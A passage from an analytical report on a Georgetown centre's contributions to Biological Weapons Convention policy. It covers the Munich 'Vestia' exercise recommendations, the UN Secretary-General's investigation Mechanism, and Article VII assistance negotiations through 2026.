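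Security professionals wanted the participants to consider a firewall between investigators and health workers, which they saw as essential for reliable attribution. Public health leaders feared that it would deprive them of information they needed to save lives. Humanitarian workers depend on all sides in a war zone seeing them as neutral, and they worried that they could lose access to patients if people thought they were collecting evidence. Wilton Park's 2017 report raised the same concern, along with humanitarian workers' duty to keep patients' information confidential.

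The word "firewall" obscures that information would flow in two directions. The main risk in investigators telling doctors what they have learned about the pathogen is to secrecy, while doctors who give investigators patients' records may lose the patients' trust. A rule could require investigators to share their findings with doctors while tightly restricting their access to patients' records. Most participants accepted that everyone, including security officials, had a duty to share anything that could help the medical response, but they did not work out how. Later in 2019, VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verifying treaties, ran an exercise on how UN investigators could cooperate with police, health bodies and relief organisations (VERTIC, 2019).

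Participants also pointed out that Vestia was an easy case in one respect, because its government wanted help. A government that refused to report an outbreak or admit investigators would be much harder to deal with.

### The organisers' recommendations

Cameron and colleagues made five main recommendations in their June 2019 report:

1. The Secretary-General's office should designate a permanent facilitator or unit to coordinate the response to deliberate and other unusual, high-consequence outbreaks.
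2. By December 2019 the Secretary-General should appoint a temporary expert panel, led by that facilitator or unit, to develop tools for filling the gaps.
3. The Secretary-General and the head of WHO should hold a meeting in 2020 on how to share genetic information quickly between the health and security sectors.
4. The Secretary-General should ensure that there is a clear and regularly practised process for investigating alleged attacks and identifying the attackers, with a stronger team that could deploy quickly.
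5. UN member states should urgently increase funding for pandemic preparedness, including biosecurity.

The report states that these are the organisers' views and should not be attributed to the participants. This matters most for the first, on which the participants were divided. The organisers' version partly concedes to the opponents, because the facilitator would bring agencies together and plan with them but not run operations.

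It also departs from the mapping study, in which Katz and her co-authors had named UNODA in December 2018 as a body that could be given authority over the response. Six months later, she and her fellow organisers wanted the facilitator to work outside UNODA, WHO and OCHA. The new position makes sense, since an official inside one of the three would have trouble coordinating the other two, but the report does not explain the change.

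### Coordination without a coordinator

The UN does not appear to have created the permanent post or unit. UNODA's *About the UN BioRisk Working Group (UN-BRWG)* describes the nearest equivalent, an inter-agency group that the Secretary-General established in August 2020 and that UNODA and WHO lead together. By November 2022 the group had surveyed the UN system's readiness, written guidance for UN bodies on deliberate attacks and tested it in an exercise for directors. Its second phase includes more detailed operating procedures and exercises for more senior officials.

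This group is closer to the expert panel in the second recommendation than to the facilitator in the first. The organisers wanted the facilitator to be independent of three agencies, and two of them are in charge of the group. Its published aims do not include deciding who would lead in a crisis. Munich deserves credit for little of this work, because some of it was already under way. Since 2017 the BWC's support unit had been coordinating a Canadian-funded project to draft a "Bio-Emergency Management Framework", modelled on a plan that international organisations use for radiation emergencies.

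The draft framework sets out how international organisations would respond to a deliberate outbreak and cooperate with each other. It is informal and non-binding, and leaves each organisation's responsibilities unchanged. In November 2019 the project tested emergency communications with 45 representatives of 19 UN offices and several other organisations, according to the Global Partnership account. The partners expected to finish the framework by the end of 2020. The working group's second phase still included fitting it into the UN's general crisis management policy.

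Progress on sharing genetic information has been slow. In 2019 the Munich participants worried that countries might delay sharing because of the Nagoya Protocol, which gives countries rights over their genetic resources. Governments have since taken up a broader version of the problem in the WHO Pandemic Agreement. In November 2026 they were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens, genetic data and the resulting vaccines, and aimed to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The fifth recommendation, for more money, is too general to trace to any particular decision.

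### Investigators on call

The fourth recommendation, which concerned the Secretary-General's Mechanism, has fared better. The mechanism can investigate alleged attacks without the Security Council's approval (Peace Research Institute Frankfurt [PRIF], 2026). The Wilton Park participants considered a new investigative body or a second mechanism under the BWC, but concluded that strengthening the existing mechanism was probably the most realistic choice. Participants in Munich also thought a biological version of the OPCW was not politically feasible.

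The Mechanism's roster of qualified experts grew by about 30% over roughly four years, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2025). UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists 649 experts as of July 2026, alongside 139 senior consultants and 102 laboratories. Far fewer of these experts have had recent training. Sixteen people took the basic course in July 2026, the seventh time it had been held since 2022. If the other six were about the same size, roughly 110 people have taken the course since 2022, equal to about a sixth of the current roster.

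The laboratories have also had more practice. Germany's Robert Koch Institute sends them test samples to check the quality of their work. In a real case, at least two laboratories would analyse identical sets of samples, to avoid relying heavily on one laboratory, as happened with Yellow Rain. Spiez Laboratory's *10th UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop 2025* (2025) notes that the standard of proof may have to be high because courts could ask for the results years later.

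The largest recent test was a ten-day field exercise in Berlin in September 2022, which Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*. In the exercise, 19 experts from 16 countries investigated an outbreak among refugees in a fictional country, which accused its neighbour of an attack. The team had to negotiate with officials, get through difficult border crossings, interview witnesses, take samples and deal with the press. Brackmann and colleagues conclude that the Mechanism was ready for use, though all of them had helped to organise or evaluate the exercise. They also found weaknesses in planning, sampling and interviewing, and trainers have since added courses on the last two.

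That conclusion looks optimistic because the Mechanism has never investigated an alleged biological attack. Its three missions, to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and to Syria in 2013, all concerned chemical weapons. It also hasn't had the regular practice that the Munich organisers wanted, since eight years passed between the first full field exercise, in 2014, and the one in Berlin. UNODA scheduled a smaller pilot simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

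Staffing is probably the biggest weakness. The UN's regular budget pays for one part-time employee to work on the Mechanism, and donor governments pay for three more, according to the Stimson Center. Donors also fund all the training. In March 2026 Britain gave another $847,500, which helps but does not give UNODA a predictable annual budget. The OPCW, by contrast, has a permanent staff of trained inspectors. A UN team is supposed to leave within 48 hours of the Secretary-General's decision, and its members would come from many countries and might never have worked together.

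The team would also have no power to force its way in. The Stimson workshop in December 2025 brought together people who had worked in Syria, Libya, Iraq and other dangerous places. They advised planners to assume that any future investigation would face obstruction, disinformation or physical danger, even if the host government had formally agreed to it. They also warned that a team might never deploy, or might find nothing.

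The organisers want a mandate to identify attackers, and its absence is another gap. UNODA describes the Mechanism's task as establishing the facts of an alleged use. The 2013 mission to Syria found that chemical weapons had been used in four of the seven cases it examined, but it had no mandate to say who had used them.

### Outbreaks of unknown origin

After COVID-19, NTI turned to outbreaks of unknown origin, a problem that the Vestia scenario had largely left out. WHO can study a natural outbreak, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism can investigate an alleged attack, but neither is well suited to cases where the origin is unclear. A government has to present convincing evidence of an attack to get a UN investigation, but it may have none or may not want to accuse anyone.

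NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* (2021) proposed a new body to establish the source of such outbreaks. Angela Kane, a former head of UNODA who had taken part in Munich, argued for it in an article that NTI publicised. NTI also convened two groups of experts on the details, and argued that the body would fit best in the Secretary-General's office, where the Munich organisers had wanted to put their facilitator. NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a later exercise with 22 senior leaders, again called the existing arrangements inadequate.

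The proposal does not seem to have got further than this. Its advantage over the current system is that investigators could start work before anyone had made an accusation, while the evidence was still fresh. But it would compete for money and political support with a Mechanism that already has too little of both. It would also leave unsolved the problem that the Georgetown map showed, because an assessment body could say where an outbreak came from, but somebody else would still have to coordinate the doctors, aid workers and police.

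## What has the Center asked of the treaty's members, and what has been done?

Only governments make decisions at BWC meetings, and they work by consensus, so a single delegation can block a proposal. Like other non-governmental organisations (NGOs), the Center joins or delivers statements, holds side events, and is sometimes invited to speak as a guest expert.

NGOs can address the treaty's members fairly easily. At the annual meeting in December 2019, delegates heard a joint NGO statement and then nine separate ones, including Georgetown's, according to CBW Events' *The 2019 Meeting of States Parties* (2019). NTI (2018) reported that more than 40 individuals and organisations had endorsed the previous year's joint statement. NGOs and governments also hold talks, called side events, around the official sessions, often at breakfast or lunch. By 2019 there were too many for Richard Guthrie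 to list in his daily reports.

Getting delegates to use a proposal is harder. Small delegations may be the most receptive, since some have only one person available for most of a meeting. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that NGOs can help by explaining technical developments in terms delegations can act on.

### The expert meetings

The Center took most of its ideas to the Meeting of Experts on Assistance, Response and Preparedness (MX4). In 2017, members had agreed to hold five expert meetings, including MX4, every year from 2018 to 2020, but the pandemic delayed the third round until 2021. UNODA's *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention* lists MX4's topics, which included guidelines for requesting help under Article VII, a database of available assistance, mobile biomedical units, and attacks on crops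 or livestock.

MX4 could not adopt the Center's proposals or any others. Delegates were there to exchange ideas, and many expected the annual meeting each December to turn the results into decisions. But the 2018 annual meeting reached no consensus on the expert meetings' deliberations or on any possible outcomes. The next year's report also lacked substance and barely mentioned the expert meetings, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *2019 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*.

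### What the Center proposed

On 15 August 2018 the Center and NTI held a side event at MX4, where they previewed the Munich exercise, demonstrated the online stakeholder map and presented research on how governments ask each other for help (NTI, 2018). The Center released a white paper on these requests for help and set out the findings in slides titled *Assistance Following a Deliberate Biological Event* (Georgetown Center for Global Health Science & Security, 2018).

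Because Article VII had no procedure for requesting help, the researchers looked for models elsewhere. They found formal request procedures in six countries, including Australia, Japan and the United States, and in seven international bodies, including NATO, the OPCW and OCHA. Most procedures were based on a law or policy and specified in advance which authority was in charge. Eleven of the countries and organisations had standard forms or templates, which the researchers compared with earlier suggestions for the BWC.

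The earlier suggestions held up well, since most of the items in them also appeared on existing forms. The Center identified three more for members to consider:

- an estimate of how many people were affected
- a forecast for the next 24, 48 and 72 hours
- the point of entry for aid deliveries

These are sensible questions for anyone deciding what aid to send, but a 72-hour forecast would be more useful after an earthquake or a chemical attack than in many epidemics. If a disease takes a week or two to produce symptoms, almost everyone who will fall ill in the next 72 hours has already caught it, so governments sending help would need to look further ahead.

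The slides also covered governance, proposing that members choose in advance a centre to receive requests and coordinate the response, keep an up-to-date database of resources, and identify the triggers that would shift responsibility from one organisation to another. The coordinating centre resembles the facilitator in the later Munich report, and the proposal on triggers follows from the stakeholder map.

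In August 2019 Katz returned to MX4 as a "Friend of the Meeting", an invited speaker, and spoke to the plenary about governing the response to a deliberate event. According to Georgetown University, the Center's side event that year covered tracking money for global health security, an inventory of the activities involved in responding to an outbreak, and a plan to bring together what NGOs could offer the treaty's members.

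That plan produced the *Catalogue of Civil Society Assistance to States Parties* (2019), which the Center presented at the annual meeting in December 2019, where it also launched a second white paper. The catalogue, compiled jointly with the Stimson Center, has 18 entries, half of them from universities, think tanks and research institutes. Each entry gives a contact for governments that want help. VERTIC offered free advice on drafting national laws to carry out the treaty, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy offered workshops and exercises for diplomats. The University of Hamburg listed two online monitoring tools, last updated in 2016 and 2017, and asked for contributions so that it could update them.

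Alexandra Phelan, a global health lawyer at the Center, spoke at two BWC meetings in 2021. At MX4 she spoke in Mandarin Chinese, delivering a joint NGO statement to which the Center had contributed. According to the Center, she gave its own statement at the annual meeting, supporting Articles VI and VII and investigations under the Secretary-General's Mechanism. These procedures already existed on paper, and supporting them was a more modest position than seeking the new post the Center had wanted in 2019.

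### How a request for help would work

No member has invoked Article VII, so any account of how it would work is partly guesswork. Suppose Vestia, the fictional country in the Munich exercise, belonged to the BWC and wanted the other members' help.

Vestia's government would itself have to send the request to the Security Council. The Trench's *Operationalising BTWC Article VII* (2022) describes this as the only course the treaty offers. There is no agreed procedure, so Vestia would have to guess what the Council wanted to know. The standard form that the Center studied would help with this.

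The Council would then have to decide that a violation of the treaty had put Vestia in danger. At least nine of its 15 members would have to vote in favour, with no permanent member voting against. They would probably want evidence first, perhaps from the Secretary-General's Mechanism or from an investigation of their own under Article VI. The Trench adds that even findings from a very good national laboratory might need confirmation from another laboratory, preferably international and neutral.

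Proof that someone had used a biological weapon might still not lead the Council to a decision. If a terrorist group had claimed responsibility, as in the Munich scenario, a member that wanted to avoid deciding could argue that nobody had shown that any state had violated the treaty.

A permanent member could also veto the decision to protect itself or an ally. The closest precedent is from 2022, when Russia became the first country to invoke Article VI. It alleged that public health laboratories in Ukraine with American support were breaking the treaty. Ukraine and the United States denied this, and the Council rejected Russia's proposal. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of cooperation under the treaty, recounts the dispute. Russia asked for an investigation, not help, but the episode suggests the kind of argument that a request under Article VII could start.

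If the Council did agree, every other member would have a duty to "provide or support" assistance. The article sets no minimum, so one government might send a field hospital and another a small donation. It also names nobody to match the offers to Vestia's needs. WHO and OCHA would probably do much of that work, as they do in other emergencies.

Others could still help Vestia after a veto. WHO could already be working there under the International Health Regulations, and friendly governments could send doctors without asking the Council. But Vestia would lose the promise that all the treaty's members would come to its aid. That promise is also meant to deter attacks, because the prospect of united help for the victim should, according to UNODA, make biological weapons less useful to an attacker.

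The Center's catalogue doesn't really fit into this sequence, because it supports Article X, on peaceful cooperation, not Article VII. Vestia might have used the catalogue years earlier to find someone to train its officials or draft its laws. During an outbreak, Vestia would need laboratories, medicines and staff, so the resource database that the Center proposed in 2018 would be much more useful.

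### Should help wait for a decision?

The medical case for helping immediately is very strong, because an infectious disease can spread while diplomats debate. Investigators may also never find proof of an attack, as with Yellow Rain. Members acknowledged the problem when they put a prompt response "without preconditions" on MX4's agenda, and past Review Conferences have accepted that members could send emergency aid on request while the Security Council was still considering the case.

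There are reasons to be cautious about using Article VII, however. Jean Pascal Zanders starts The Trench's *Implementing BTWC Article VII* from the principle that the BWC is a disarmament treaty, and so an instrument of international security, even though Article VII overlaps greatly with global health. If members treated every suspicious outbreak as a case for Article VII, they could turn it into a second system of health aid, competing with WHO for the same teams and money. A request also implies that somebody has broken the treaty, so a government could use one to smear a rival. The need for a Council decision gives some protection against that.

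These are mostly objections to invoking the article early, and they apply much less to sending help early. Governments can provide medical aid on humanitarian grounds at once, with suitable protection for their staff, and leave the accusation to the Council. The Center's three additions to the request form would fit this approach, because a health ministry could supply all of them without knowing who was responsible. But aid without a Council decision is voluntary, so a poor country with few allies might not get much.

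### What members have agreed so far

Since 2023 members have discussed these questions in the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. Besides Article VII and verification, the group must also cover cooperation under Article X, science and technology, confidence-building, national laws and the treaty's institutions.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair submitted that October, contained two concrete measures on Article VII. The first would encourage members to adopt voluntary guidelines, which a country could use as a template when asking the Security Council for help. Under the second, the Implementation Support Unit would create a database of needs and offers, including mobile laboratories, response teams, equipment and individual experts. Governments would pay for and operate whatever they offered.

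Both measures resemble what the Center presented in 2018, but the resemblance is poor evidence that the Center influenced them. Members had already supported a database at their 2016 Review Conference, and the Center said its findings on request forms supported earlier proposals. The draft did not include the Center's more ambitious proposals. It mentioned only a "possible coordinating role" for the United Nations, with no designated centre, and its recommendations on Article VII included no triggers for handing responsibility from one organisation to another.

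The database would also need staff and money. The draft would increase the Implementation Support Unit from four people to seven, mainly to support two larger proposals, a mechanism for Article X cooperation and another for reviewing science. Some members have a record of paying late or not at all. Because of this, delegates had to hold one day of the 2018 annual meeting informally and without interpreters.

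The Working Group did not adopt the report in December 2025, which SIPRI attributes to procedural deadlock. CBW Events (2026) reported that members quickly arranged an extra session for February 2026 to maintain momentum. They took the days for it from the session planned for August.

In 2026 the treaty's members agreed on the Article VII recommendations only *ad referendum*, according to a summary of UNODA's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Under this procedure, negotiators settle parts of a text provisionally, and no government has to stand by its agreement if they never accept the whole. The guidelines and the database therefore depend on the outcome of arguments about other subjects.

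Members disagreed on many points at the ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification and objected to text that would let donors outside the treaty's membership, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation. Exporting countries wanted to keep control over sales of sensitive equipment, while importing countries wanted a way to challenge refusals. The chair set aside two further disputes, over the use of consensus in the new bodies and the role of the annual meeting. CBW Events reported that Russia and Iran had raised objections in other recent sessions, although the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft.

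By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or in informal talks, but the rest included some of the oldest disagreements in the treaty's history. Negotiators had used 55 working days since 2023 and had only five left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

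Those five days are the last session, which UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists for 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Even a successful session would only send recommendations to that conference. The chair has warned that members may need to find ways for the conference to put decisions into effect immediately, because anything that only starts another process could have to wait for the next Review Conference, in 2032.

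Some delegates have privately wondered about moving the work to another forum if the talks fail. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, because investigations of alleged use would fall within its scope. The move might help investigators, but the Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article VII, so it would not help a country under attack get organised assistance.

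### The Center's work since 2022

The Center has played little visible part in this stage of the negotiations. Its page on deliberate events lists no BWC meeting after 2021. The catalogue has continued and still lists Georgetown as co-compiler. Stimson Center's *Catalogue of Civil Society Assistance for BWC States Parties* (2024) includes an edition for 2023. The Center has shown little public sign of other work on biological weapons since 2022.

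This may be because Katz was back at the State Department until the end of 2024 and Open Philanthropy's exit grant of 2020 covered only two years. Other organisations have continued to work on the subject. In May and July 2026 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted a workshop and a tabletop exercise on putting Article VII into practice, and UNODA published the findings in August with American support.
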